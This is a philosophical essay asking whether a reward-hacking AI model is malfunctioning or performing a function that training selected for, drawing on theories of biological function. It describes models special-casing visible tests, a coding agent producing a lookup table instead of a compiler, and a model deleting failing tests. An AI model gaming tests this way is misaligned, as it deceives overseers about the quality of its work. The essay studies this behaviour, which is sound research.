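# Reward hacking as proper function: selection history, designers' intentions and what counts as a defective AI model

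## Reward hacking and how training shapes behaviour

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an artificial intelligence (AI) model a high score on the measure its training uses while failing the task its designers had in mind. For instance, training may use automatic tests to score a model that writes computer programs. The model can earn full marks by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. This model looks broken to its designers, but training shaped it by rewarding this behaviour.

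Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, define reward hacking as an agent's discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and add that the agent is often optimizing its objective exactly as specified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses failures of AI systems under the heading "Risks from malfunctions" and equates reliability with how far a system functions as its developer or user intended. By that standard the test-gaming model malfunctions, though it may be working perfectly if judged by what its training favoured. The second verdict has support in the philosophy of biology, where many hold that the function of a trait is the effect for which selection favoured it. If training is a kind of selection, a reward-hacking model may be performing its function.

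Here, a thing's function is what it is supposed to do, as opposed to whatever it happens to do. A particular thing malfunctions when it fails to perform its function. A defect is any failure of a model to meet the standard by which people should judge it. Since that standard is in dispute, a model might turn out to be defective without malfunctioning.

### How training changes a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long series of calculations. These calculations use adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters, and large models have billions of them. Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. They choose a formula, called the loss, that gives a higher value the worse the model does on its training examples. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes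 training as gradually tweaking the parameters to lower that value.

The usual method of tweaking is gradient descent. For each weight, the training program calculates the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then moves the weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and its loss is (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 5 the loss is 4 and the slope is also 4, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 4.6, where the loss is 2.56. Further steps bring *w* close to 3. A real training run repeatedly alters one model in this way, adjusting all its weights at once.

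A language model's first training stage is pre-training, in which the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, which doesn't need correct answers for the model to copy. The model makes an attempt, and a reward function (a rule that developers write or another model learns) gives the attempt a numerical score. The training program then adjusts the weights, again in small steps along a slope, so that attempts become more probable if their reward is above average and less probable if it is below. The model's policy is its overall pattern of behaviour, meaning the probability of each action in each situation.

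The reward is a number that sets the direction and size of the changes to the model's weights. The word "reward" can misleadingly suggest something the model receives, but the number need never appear in its input. Reward applies only to behaviour that occurs, so training cannot directly strengthen a trick the model never tries.

For mathematics and programming, developers often compute the reward with an automatic check. In programming this is typically a set of unit tests, short programs that run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that such objective checks are easier to cheat than people often assume, because a check of only the final answer gives an honest derivation and a lucky or fabricated one the same score.

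Rudner and Toner offer useful terms for describing where a system departs from what its designer wants. The ideal specification is the task as the designer wants it done, the design specification is the proxy the designer builds into training, and the revealed specification is what the system does in use. In reward hacking, the system's behaviour fits the design specification very well, but it departs from the ideal specification because the design specification does too.

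### The coding example

Suppose a model is being trained by reinforcement learning to write programs, and its measured reward is the share of visible tests that its program passes. The program's true value is the score its designers would give it if they could check it on every input that matters.

| What the model does | Average measured reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a general solution | 0.6 | 0.6 |
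| Special-cases the visible tests | 1.0 | 0 |
| Gives up | 0 | 0 |

A general solution is a real attempt at the problem, but it earns only 0.6 on average because the problems are hard. A program that special-cases the tests compares its input with the known test inputs and prints a stored answer when it finds a match, but it is useless on any other input.

A model will usually mix these behaviours. If it writes a general solution with probability *g* and special-cases with probability *s*, its average measured reward is 0.6*g* + *s* and its average true value is 0.6*g*. Moving a tenth of its attempts from general solutions to special-casing raises the measured reward by 0.04 and lowers the true value by 0.06. Training on the measured reward favours that move, though how fast it happens depends on how often the model special-cases to begin with.

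The example is simplified but realistic. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build large programs against one set of tests while a second set stayed hidden. One task was to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a machine can run. OpenAI's agent Codex produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs that passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it compared candidates by visible score alone. It chose between finished programs without changing the model's weights, whereas training changes how likely the model is to produce each kind of program.

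### Defining reward hacking formally

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a paper for the 2022 NeurIPS conference, gave the first formal definition. They compare two reward functions, a proxy (the measured reward) and the true reward, across a set of policies. Write *J*proxy(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π collects, and *J*true(π) for its average true reward. The proxy is hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

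*J*proxy(π) < *J*proxy(π′) and *J*true(π) > *J*true(π′).

In words, moving from π to π′ looks like an improvement by the proxy and is a loss in truth.

The coding example meets the condition, which requires only one reversal. Special-casing scores higher than the general solution on measured reward (1.0 to 0.6) but lower on true value (0 to 0.6). No other pair in the table is reversed. The general solution has a higher measured reward and a higher true value than giving up, while special-casing has a higher measured reward than giving up and the same true value.

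Reversals are hard to avoid altogether. If the designers switch to easier tests, so that a general solution also earns 1.0 while its true value stays at 0.6, there is no longer a reversal among the three pure behaviours. But a reversal appears again if the model can mix these behaviours. A model that always special-cases earns 1.0 and is worth 0, while a model that writes a general solution half the time and otherwise gives up earns 0.5 and is worth 0.3. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across the set of all policies, including those that leave actions to chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two reward functions rates every policy the same. Less trivial unhackable proxies are guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is restricted, for instance to a finite set.

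So nearly every practical reward function is hackable in this sense, which limits what we can learn about a particular model from the label. Hackability is a relation between two reward functions, and Skalse and colleagues stress that it is far from guaranteeing that hacking will occur. They also call their definition arguably too strict, since it counts reversals that no training run would plausibly reach. For example, a dish-washing robot that solved climate change instead of washing dishes would score badly on the proxy reward and very well on the true one, but this reversal is no cause for concern.

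In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as a language model's behaviour before reinforcement learning. A reward function counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speed goes with shorter journeys. After optimization, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the vehicles behind them waited indefinitely.

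Skalse and colleagues ask whether a reversal exists anywhere among the available policies, while Laidlaw and colleagues ask whether optimization has left the designers worse off than before. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses Laidlaw and colleagues' later definition and describes it as the less strict of the two.

In the coding example, suppose the base model writes a general solution in 50 percent of attempts, special-cases in 1 percent and gives up in the rest. Measured reward and true value then correlate at about 0.95, so the tests are a good proxy, and the base model's true value is 0.3. If training produces a model that always special-cases, true value falls to 0, and this is reward hacking. But suppose training stops earlier, when the model writes general solutions in two thirds of attempts and special-cases in the rest. Measured reward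 is now 0.73 and true value is 0.4. The designers are still better off than with the base model, so by this definition no hacking has occurred, even though the model special-cases in a third of its attempts.

So the verdict depends on where the model started. Neth gives an example where the starting point also matters in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on when maximizing a simplified measure does harm. True value is the sum of happiness and beauty, resources are limited, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing the proxy leads to a true value of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who started at 6 but a slight gain for someone who started at 4. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a different reference point, the value that results if nobody deploys the agent. If that value is 0 in the coding example, a model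 that always special-cases is useless but not harmful, at least until somebody relies on its programs.

These comparisons are useful for deciding whether to train or deploy a model. They are less useful for questions about function, because functions belong to particular traits and dispositions, which an average over a whole policy can hide. Wang and colleagues' description fits those questions better. They describe hacking as a shift of probability towards outputs that score high on the proxy at the expense of the true objective. The plain definition, scoring well on the measured reward in a way that fails the intended task, applies even to single attempts. By that definition, the model with the mixed record hacks one time in three, whatever it did before training.

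### Lack of ability and goal misgeneralization

Reward hacking requires a high score as well as a low true value. In the coding example, a model that gives up delivers nothing, but it isn't reward hacking because it also scores nothing. A model that writes general solutions that often fail isn't reward hacking either, but is not yet good enough at the task.

In practice, reward hacking is hard to distinguish from poor engineering, because researchers see test results and have to infer the cause. Zhao and colleagues measure hacking as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. On a database task, one program passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the agent had written each feature separately and the features failed in combination. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate hacking, and they found such failures much more common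 than outright exploits. They also found larger gaps in weaker models, as one would expect if the measure picks up poor engineering as well as gaming.

The effect of improving the tests is more telling. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, while the gap on the compiler task grew by 25. They think better tests help an agent that has the ability but lacks the signal, and can backfire when the work is beyond the agent's ability. That seems right, and it suggests a rough rule that fixing the reward should remove a hack but won't supply a missing skill.

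Goal misgeneralization occurs when a capable model pursues a wrong goal even though the training reward was right. Wang and colleagues list the term among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking, but the causes differ. In a version of the coding example where the tests are secret and too varied to special-case, only general solutions earn reward, and the measured reward ranks the model's options correctly. After training, a user gives the model a new task and permission to edit the test files, which no training task had allowed. The model deletes the tests its program fails, because it learned to make tests pass, and in training it could do that only by solving the problem.

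This matters for the puzzle about function. A model that training repeatedly rewarded for special-casing tests is, in a plain sense, doing what training favoured when it special-cases them. But a model that deletes tests, having never deleted any in training, was never rewarded for doing so. To say that this model is also doing what selection shaped it to do, one must first show that training favoured passing tests over solving problems, even though the two always came together at the time.

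## Functions that come from a history of selection

A healthy heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but pumping is its function and the noise is a by-product. Many philosophers of biology explain this difference by the history of selection. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, and those descendants inherited similar hearts. The noise came with the pumping but didn't contribute to this success, since a silent heart that pumped would have served the animals just as well.

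According to the selected-effects (or etiological) theory, a trait's function is the effect of its earlier instances that explains why the trait exists or persists now. Hearts, for example, were selected for pumping, which caused them to spread, and not for the noise they make. The suggestion that a reward-hacking model does what training shaped it to do relies on the same kind of explanation.

Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1959 that the function of a part is the effect that helps keep the organism in proper working order, whatever the part's history. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, replied that being in working order just means being able to perform one's functions, which makes the definition circular. If "working order" means life and health instead, the definition gives wrong answers. In some species of salmon, the sex organs kill their owner by performing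 their function. Other effects improve health without being functions. Adrenalin speeds up the metabolism and so helps overweight people lose harmful fat, and heart sounds help doctors diagnose disease.

Defining functions by their selection history handles these cases well. The salmon's sex organs spread because they produced young salmon, regardless of their effect on the parents, and hearts were common long before anyone listened to one for medical reasons.

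### Wright's analysis and the leaking hose

Larry Wright put the historical idea at the centre of the debate in an article of 1973. By his analysis, the function of X is Z if and only if

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts are there because they pump, and blood circulates as a consequence. Their thumping does not explain why they are there. The same two conditions apply to artefacts, such as the pointer of a sundial, which is there because it casts a shadow that tells the time. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) credits Wright's article with reorienting the debate and regards much of the later literature as refining its idea.

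Christopher Boorse published a famous counterexample to Wright's analysis in 1976. A scientist builds a laser that draws chlorine gas through a rubber hose. He notices a leak in the hose, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, which stopped him from repairing it, and the release of gas is a consequence of the leak. Both of Wright's conditions hold, but it is absurd to say that the leak has the function of releasing gas. Wright's analysis is too broad because a fault can persist through its own effects.

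Ruth Millikan's theory, first set out in a book of 1984, excludes the leak by requiring a particular kind of history. In the rough version that Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives, a thing has a direct proper function F if it meets these conditions:

- it is a reproduction of earlier things, for instance a copy or a copy of a copy;
- those earlier things actually did F, partly because of the properties that the copying passed on;
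- it exists because they did F.

A heart qualifies because earlier hearts pumped, which helped to spread the genes that build hearts. The leak fails at the start, since it is not a copy of any earlier leak. (Her theory also allows derived proper functions, which a new thing gets from the purpose of whatever produced it.)

Millikan denies that her analysis of function overlaps with Wright's at all, because his "because" does not refer to the past. Wright held that "X is there because it does Z" can't be reduced to a claim about what things like X did earlier. Millikan objects that he never explains how what a thing does now could cause it to be there now. Her own analysis needs only ordinary causation from earlier hearts to later ones.

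Karen Neander's revision ties functions in biology directly to natural selection. Under her definition, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), an organ's proper function is to do what organs of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces the organ. Inclusive fitness is success in passing on genes, including through relatives. Rubber hoses have no genotype, so the leak has no function by this definition either.

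Critics often object that William Harvey identified the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing anything about natural selection. Millikan replies that her definition is theoretical, like the definition of water as H₂O, and people could identify water correctly for centuries without knowing its composition. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) rejects that defence and keeps to conceptual analysis, but the concept it analyses is the one modern biologists use, which need not be Harvey's. This difference matters for AI because a theory of how biologists use a word may not apply to machines. Millikan's version is more likely to apply, since she intends it to cover learned behaviours, customs, words and artefacts as well as organs.

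Historical theories also differ in how much selection they require. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, distinguishes strong versions from weak ones. A strong version requires that the trait was selected over alternatives because of its effect. A weak version requires only that the trait is hereditary and that its effect helped the organism's ancestors to reproduce, even if no competing variant ever existed. The puzzle about reward hacking needs a strong version, because it depends on training having favoured a hack over an honest attempt.

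Another refinement counts only recent selection. Ostriches have wings partly because their remote ancestors flew, but the wings no longer have the function of flight. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed "modern history" versions of the theory. Griffiths asks whether the trait would probably have degenerated during the latest significant period if it had contributed nothing. Selection can maintain a trait that every member of a species already has by removing harmful mutations as they appear. On a modern-history view, a language model's habit could get one function during pre-training and a different one during later reinforcement learning.

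### Hearts that cannot pump

A heart too deformed or diseased to pump is defective because pumping is still its function. Millikan thinks explaining such cases is the central task for a theory of function. Hearts, can openers and mating displays all belong to kinds defined by what they are for, and any member of such a kind may be unable to do it. Resemblance to working members doesn't explain why the standard still applies, since a piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being a defective oar.

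History explains why a deformed heart has the function of pumping even if it cannot pump. Earlier hearts in its lineage pumped, and the lineage still has hearts because they did. The theory therefore separates having a function from performing it, which allows for malfunction.

Paul Sheldon Davies has argued that selected-effects theories can't allow for malfunction. If something is a heart because it has the capacity that selection favoured, then an organ without that capacity isn't a heart at all, so it can't be a defective one. The best answer is to define a heart by its ancestry and development rather than its present capacities, much as an animal is a mouse because its parents were mice.

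This theory can also explain how failure can be common without being malfunction. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, even though most never do, mostly because the conditions aren't right. Millikan explains such cases using the idea of normal conditions, which she argues can't be average conditions. If someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average conditions for mice would change, but the remaining mouse would be no different. Normal conditions are closer to those in which mice's dispositions actually helped them survive. A mouse that doesn't run from a cat while under water hasn't shown that its escape instinct is defective.

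### Cummins and functions without a history

Cummins thought it was a mistake to explain why a thing is there by citing its function, except for artefacts that somebody deliberately put in place. He held that scientists usually cite functions to explain how a system does something complicated. They break the system's capacity down into simpler capacities of its parts. On an assembly line, each worker's function is whatever they do that helps explain how the line makes its product.

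His definition has two conditions. Relative to a given explanation of what a system can do, the function of a part is to do F just in case

- the part is capable of doing F in the system, and
- the explanation is a good one and appeals to that capability.

Philosophers call these causal-role functions, and they don't depend on an item's history. The heart's causal-role function is to pump blood, relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste around the body.

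The heart could have the function of making noise relative to a different explanation. Cummins considers an account of how the circulatory system produces its characteristic sound, to which the heart contributes the throbbing. He replies that such an explanation has little value unless the parts do much simpler things than the whole and their complex organisation accounts for the difference. The noise is hardly more sophisticated than its components, so there is little point in talking about functions there. He admits that this is a matter of degree.

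Reward hacking easily passes that test. Suppose researchers want to explain how the model in the coding example earns full marks by special-casing. They might find one part of the network that recognises test inputs and another that supplies the stored answers. Each part has a function relative to that explanation. If the researchers instead wanted to explain how the model solves programming problems, the same parts would probably have no function, because they don't help to solve them. Causal-role analysis is useful for such explanations, but it doesn't determine which of the model's capacities we should care about.

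It also leaves little room for malfunction, since a part must be able to perform its function in order to have it. A heart that can't pump doesn't have the causal-role function of pumping. Cummins knew that people speak of things failing to do what someone designed them to do, but he deliberately set aside functions that depend on anyone's intentions. Millikan accepts his account as a description of what it means to function *as* something. She notes that clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle but have no purpose, and that nothing is wrong with a cloud that produces no rain.

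According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some supporters of Cummins's approach say that biology can do without the concept of malfunction, while others define abnormal functioning as statistically unusual functioning. A statistical standard would suit AI models poorly. If most models trained on a certain set of tests learned to cheat, an honest model would count as abnormal.

Cummins also argued directly against the historical theory. Some single-celled animals have a contractile vacuole, which pumps out excess water. In fresh water this keeps them from bursting. Some marine species have the vacuole too, although their problem is losing water. In both cases an animal has a vacuole because its genetic plan specifies one, and the success of animals with that plan never alters the plan. Natural selection can only remove bad plans, so it explains which kinds of animal survive but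 not why any particular animal has a vacuole.

In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru offers a way round this objection by tracing the ancestry of one particular animal. That animal's heart exists partly because pumping hearts kept its ancestors alive long enough to reproduce. This answer seems good enough for hearts. Cummins's objection also depends on natural selection leaving the plan unchanged, whereas in training the scores alter the plan by changing the model's weights.

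### Garson's generalized theory

Natural selection is too slow to give functions to things that appear within one lifetime, such as habits, so several philosophers have looked for faster kinds of selection. David Papineau appealed to learning, and Fred Dretske to conditioning. Godfrey-Smith suggested that behaviours an animal learns by trial and error can have functions, because reinforcement retains some behaviours while others die out. The psychologist Edward Thorndike had already described learning this way in 1905 with his "Law of Effect", under which behaviour with satisfying results becomes more frequent.

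Perhaps each performance of a habit counts as a copy of earlier ones, in which case learning fits Millikan's definition. Justin Garson's main example, neural selection, can't be treated that way. A developing brain grows many more synapses (connections between nerve cells) than the adult brain keeps. The synapses compete, and those whose signals coincide with their neighbours' tend to survive while the rest disappear. A surviving synapse has lasted longer than its rivals because of what it did, but it hasn't copied itself.

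Garson thinks a synapse has a function if it outlasts others because of what it does. Its effects explain why it is still there when the one beside it has gone, just as pumping explains why hearts are there. On his generalized selected-effects theory, a trait's function is therefore the activity that led to its differential reproduction *or* its differential retention within a population. Retention is differential when some members last longer than others because of differences in what they do.

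Dropping the requirement of reproduction brings back the problem of Boorse's hose, because leaks that knock out the repairman last longer than leaks that don't. Hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones, yet nobody thinks that hardness has the function of resisting waves. Garson answers by requiring a "population" whose members interact in ways that affect one another's chances of lasting, as synapses do when they compete for the same target. Rocks on a beach don't interact in this way, and neither do leaks in separate laboratories.

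This excludes the awkward cases, but it relies heavily on one condition, and it is far from obvious what the population would be when a developer trains a single neural network. But a network in training doesn't have offspring, so without something like Garson's extension there would be little reason to consider the idea.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, quote Garson as saying that nothing in biology has a function until it has gone through a few rounds of selection. If the theory applies to training, the trick of special-casing a test has no function the first time a model happens to use it, even if it earns the top score. It can acquire a function only after reward has made it more common.

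### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a creature that forms by accident in a swamp and is identical to him, molecule for molecule. It has no ancestors, and nobody made it. Millikan discusses a similar chance duplicate and accepts her theory's implication that the organ in its chest does not have the function of pumping blood, even though it pumps blood and keeps the duplicate alive.

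Many people find this hard to believe. If function depended on what a thing is like now, an exact duplicate would have the same functions as the original, and a doctor would treat Swampman's blocked arteries like anyone else's.

Millikan compares the duplicate's heart to fool's gold. People who know what "gold" means can still mistake fool's gold for it, because it has the marks by which they usually recognise gold. Complex and useful structure is likewise an excellent sign of function in the real world, where nothing remotely as complex as a human body has ever arisen without the right kind of history. But it is only a sign of function, just as turning litmus paper red is only a sign of acidity.

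She adds that no norms apply to the duplicate. Its parts have no history that determines what they are supposed to do, so none of them could be defective. This follows from her theory, but critics find it the hardest part to believe. If the organ stopped, Swampman would die, and it sounds odd to insist that nothing had gone wrong with it. A defender can reply that the stoppage is bad for Swampman without being a malfunction, since harm and malfunction are separate things that usually occur together. This implication is a drawback of the theory, but it seems reasonable to accept it in return for an explanation of malfunction in ordinary hearts.

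The same issue arises for AI. Two networks could have identical weights, one through training and the other through randomly generated numbers that happened to match. Both would special-case tests in the same way. If the selected-effects theory applies to networks, the behaviour can have a function only in the trained one. An engineer who inspected only the weights could not tell which network that was, and would have to look at the training record. Ordinary copies of a trained model don't raise this problem, because they share the original's history.

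### Are functions causes rather than effects?

García-Valdecasas and Deacon argue that selected-effects theorists have the order of explanation backwards. Part of their case applies only to what they call bare versions of the theory, which count any inherited effect of a trait as a function. The redness of heart muscle passes from parent to offspring as reliably as the heart's power to pump, so a theorist who looks only at inheritance can't explain why pumping is a function and redness isn't. Theorists who require selection *for* an effect can, because redness never helped hearts to spread.

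García-Valdecasas and Deacon also object more generally that natural selection does no physical work. It is a passive filter, which lets through or blocks traits that organisms have already produced by their own efforts. Hearts had to pump, and so keep animals alive, before selection could favour them. They conclude that function explains selection, whereas the theory requires the reverse. Tracing a function back to earlier selection only leads to earlier functions, and so on without end. They propose to define function by the work an organism does now to hold off its own decay.

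Selected-effects theorists can accept most of these facts. They hold that earlier hearts, not selection, pumped blood, and that hearts exist today because those earlier hearts did so. The "effect" in "selected effect" is an effect of the heart that was also a cause of later hearts. The regress doesn't look vicious either. The first heart-like organ only had to move fluid around a body, without having the function of doing so, and its descendants had that function because it moved fluid.

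The point about benefit is harder to dismiss. García-Valdecasas and Deacon say that selection retains a trait because the trait already benefits something, so benefit comes first in the explanation. They allow that the beneficiary may be a whole colony, as when a worker bee dies defending the hive. In Capraru's example, the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* alters the behaviour of the mice it infects in a way that helps the parasite spread. The altered behaviour has the function of propagating the parasite, but it does nothing for the mouse. The parasite still benefits, so the example is compatible with the view that a function needs a beneficiary.

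A reward hack has no obvious beneficiary. Neither the designers nor the users gain from it. Unlike a mouse, the model doesn't have to work to stay in existence, and a higher score doesn't keep anything alive. If García-Valdecasas and Deacon are right about function, a reward-hacking disposition probably has no function of its own, so it can neither perform one nor malfunction. The argument about reward hacking would then fail at its first step.

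### The argument applied to reward hacking

With a theory of this kind in place, the case for saying that a reward hacker works properly has four premises:

1. If selection favoured a trait for a certain effect, the trait has the function of producing that effect.
2. Gradient-based training is selection in the relevant sense.
3. Training selected the reward-hacking disposition for raising measured reward.
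4. A thing that performs its function does not malfunction.

The hack does raise measured reward. So the reward hacker functions properly.

No author appears to have defended this conclusion outright. The argument combines premises that people published for other purposes. The link between selection and function comes from Millikan, Neander and Garson, and the premise about malfunction follows from how they use the word. The philosophers who extended functions to learning and synapses made it possible to ask whether training is selection. Dharna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking comes close to the claim about measured reward.

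If all the premises are true, some familiar judgements are reversed. Suppose a model tries to pass a test by writing a program that stores the expected answer, but it stores the wrong one and the program fails. The model's disposition to hack would have malfunctioned, or at least failed to perform its function. A model that stored the right answer would not be defective in this respect, even though its program would be just as useless to a customer.

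Failure in use would not show that the hack had malfunctioned either. When a customer runs the program on a new input, nobody is computing a reward, so the disposition cannot do what training favoured it for. Like the mouse under water, it is outside the conditions in which its behaviour succeeded.

The conclusion still goes slightly further than the premises allow, because it is about the whole model, while selected-effects theories assign functions to traits, in this case the disposition to hack. The infected mouse's altered behaviour performs a function perfectly even though the mouse as a whole is doing badly. Similarly, a model's hacking disposition might work as training shaped it while some other part of the model fails to perform its function. A single trait can also have several functions and perform one while failing at another. If a model also has functions that come from its designers'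 purposes, the same hack could be a success by one standard and a malfunction by the other. The argument therefore shows only that the hacking disposition does not malfunction with respect to the function that training gave it.

Calling a reward hack a proper function doesn't imply that the hack is good. Selected-effects theorists use "proper" descriptively, not as praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of these theories may all agree that no claim about what ought to happen follows from a claim about function alone. Capraru makes the same point with Millikan's remark that a numerical average is also a norm, since things can depart from it. Nobody has a duty to be of average height, for example. Similarly, the infected mouse's altered behaviour has a proper function, but that gives a vet no reason to leave the parasite alone. Designers who find that their model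 hacks its reward have the same reason to retrain it whether or not the hack is a malfunction.

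## Whether gradient descent is a selection process

The argument that a reward hacker works properly depends on training being the kind of selection that gives things functions. Like natural selection, training produces complicated things that nobody designed part by part, but a selected-effects theory requires a history in which a feature exists or persists now because of what its earlier instances did. Gradient descent doesn't obviously provide such a history.

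Whether gradient descent is a selection process may depend on the kind of training. In supervised learning, developers supply the correct output for each input, and the loss measures how far the model's output departs from it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training relies only on the scores they receive.

### Stabilization by feedback

In a 2018 book, the philosopher Nicholas Shea gave up looking for a single definition of function that would cover every good case and exclude Boorse's leaking hose, and instead listed the processes that can give a feature a function. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the list as natural selection, contribution to the persistence of a single organism or system, and learning from feedback. Each process can stabilize a feature,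 meaning that the feature persists because its effects brought favourable feedback. The list is less satisfying than a definition because it doesn't explain what the hose lacks, but it lets learned behaviour have functions without requiring copies or a population inside the learner.

Butlin (2022) applies this idea to AI in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. He holds that training a neural network preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones. He also identifies five elements that selection and learning share when they give rise to standards of success, and the coding example has all five.

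| Element | Natural selection | The coding example |
|---|---|---|
| An entity whose features can change | A population | The model |
| An environment | The organisms' surroundings | The problems and their tests |
| Inputs | The conditions that face a new generation | A programming problem |
| Outputs | The effects of the organisms' traits | A program |
| Feedback | The number of offspring | The share of visible tests passed |

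In this comparison, the model corresponds to a whole population and its dispositions to traits that become more or less common. The function of a stabilized feature is to produce the effect that stabilized it.

Butlin distinguishes the functions of a system's features from the goals of the whole system. A system has goals only if its training is sensitive to how its outputs affect its later inputs. DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the score, and AlexNet, which learned to classify images from labelled photographs, both have features with functions, but only DQN meets this condition and has goals. A move that earns DQN nothing may lead to a position where points are available, whereas AlexNet's answer for one photograph has no influence on which one comes next.

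This helps with a gap in the argument about reward hacking. The argument draws a conclusion about the whole model, but selected-effects theories assign functions only to traits. When a language model writes a program, each piece of text becomes part of the input for the next, and in reinforcement learning the reward scores the finished program. That seems to meet Butlin's condition. If it does, the model as a whole has the goal of obtaining more reward, and special-casing the tests achieves it. A goal in this sense is only a standard set by the system's history, and the model need not represent it.

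Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) rely on a similar claim for a different purpose in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. According to teleosemantic theories, what a mental state represents depends on the function of the system that produces it, so on these theories a language model can represent things only if its parts have functions. They argue that training gives the parts functions, because weight configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to survive, just as traits that raise fitness are. They concede that mutation is random whereas training moves the weights towards lower loss. They think this makes no difference, since both are optimization processes, and any such process creates a clear sense in which there is a goal and normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

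That reply is not enough for a theory of selected effects, because optimization may supply a standard without supplying the kind of history the theory requires. An engineer who improves a bridge on paper is also optimizing, but the bridge gets its function from the engineer's purposes, not from a history of earlier bridges.

If stabilization does confer functions, a model's functions depend on the feedback it gets in training. Williams argues that pre-training stabilizes a disposition to produce likely text, while later training on people's ratings can stabilize a disposition to give appropriate answers. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard the news. A model with only pre-training would still succeed if it named Warsaw, because that would remain the most likely next word, but a model whose later training had favoured true answers would fail if it gave the same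 answer.

### One set of weights and no rivals

Selection normally needs several candidates, but a training run has a single set of weights. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) treats reproduction as central to Darwinism, because fitness and heritability can't be assessed without knowing which organism is the parent of which. If we called the weights after each step the offspring of the weights before it, every parent would have exactly one offspring, so no version would reproduce more than another.

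Gradient descent changes a model's weights according to the slope of the loss at their current values. It is therefore also misleading to say that it retains good combinations of weights, which suggests that it produces a range of them and discards the bad ones. In the earlier model with a single weight *w* and a loss of (*w* − 3)², the training program moved the weight from 5 to 4.6 because of the slope at 5. It didn't try out 4.6 first or compare it with 5.4, so there was never a worse version to eliminate.

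Gradient descent makes directed changes, but it is hard to see why selection would require random ones. Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, lists three things a process must have to create functions: replication, meaning that the items are largely copies of one another; variation among the items; and interaction with the environment that makes some replicate more than others. Randomness isn't on the list. If mutations in the genes for hearts were slightly more likely to improve pumping than to harm it, animals with better hearts would still leave more offspring, and pumping would still be the heart's function.

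But if mutations were so well directed that each generation had better hearts than the last, even though every animal had the same number of offspring, the improvement would be explained by whatever directed the mutations rather than by the work of earlier hearts. So Goldstein and Levinstein are right that randomness doesn't matter in itself, but directed change does matter when it replaces earlier performances as the explanation.

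Supervised learning comes close to that imaginary case. Suppose AlexNet mislabels a photograph of a panda as a bear. The training program has the correct label, so it can calculate how to change each weight to make "panda" more probable, even if the network has never given that answer. Similarly, a coding model trained on correct programs written by people would become more likely to write general solutions, even if it had never written one that passed a test.

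Artiga accepts that some learning isn't selection. A lion cub can learn how to hunt by watching older lions before it hunts itself, so its ability doesn't depend on the results of earlier attempts. Children learn grammar although nobody systematically corrects them when they say "I goed". Supervised learning is slightly different because the loss depends on the model's own output, but the direction of improvement still comes from the example, as it does for the cub.

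Butlin's claim about preservation is more plausible once a supervised model has learned the right answer. When AlexNet reliably recognises pandas, further photographs of pandas produce almost no gradient, so the weights responsible barely change. If those weights drifted and the network began to give wrong answers, training would correct them. The network's success therefore helps to explain why the disposition persists, though not how it arose. That is enough for a function in Shea's sense, but not for a theory that requires a trait to have been selected over alternatives.

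### Learning from attempts

Reinforcement learning is closer to selection because the model has to produce a behaviour before training can reward it. Its attempts vary because its outputs are partly random, and the score depends on what each attempt achieves. The weight updates are still directed, but their direction comes from the results of the model's own attempts.

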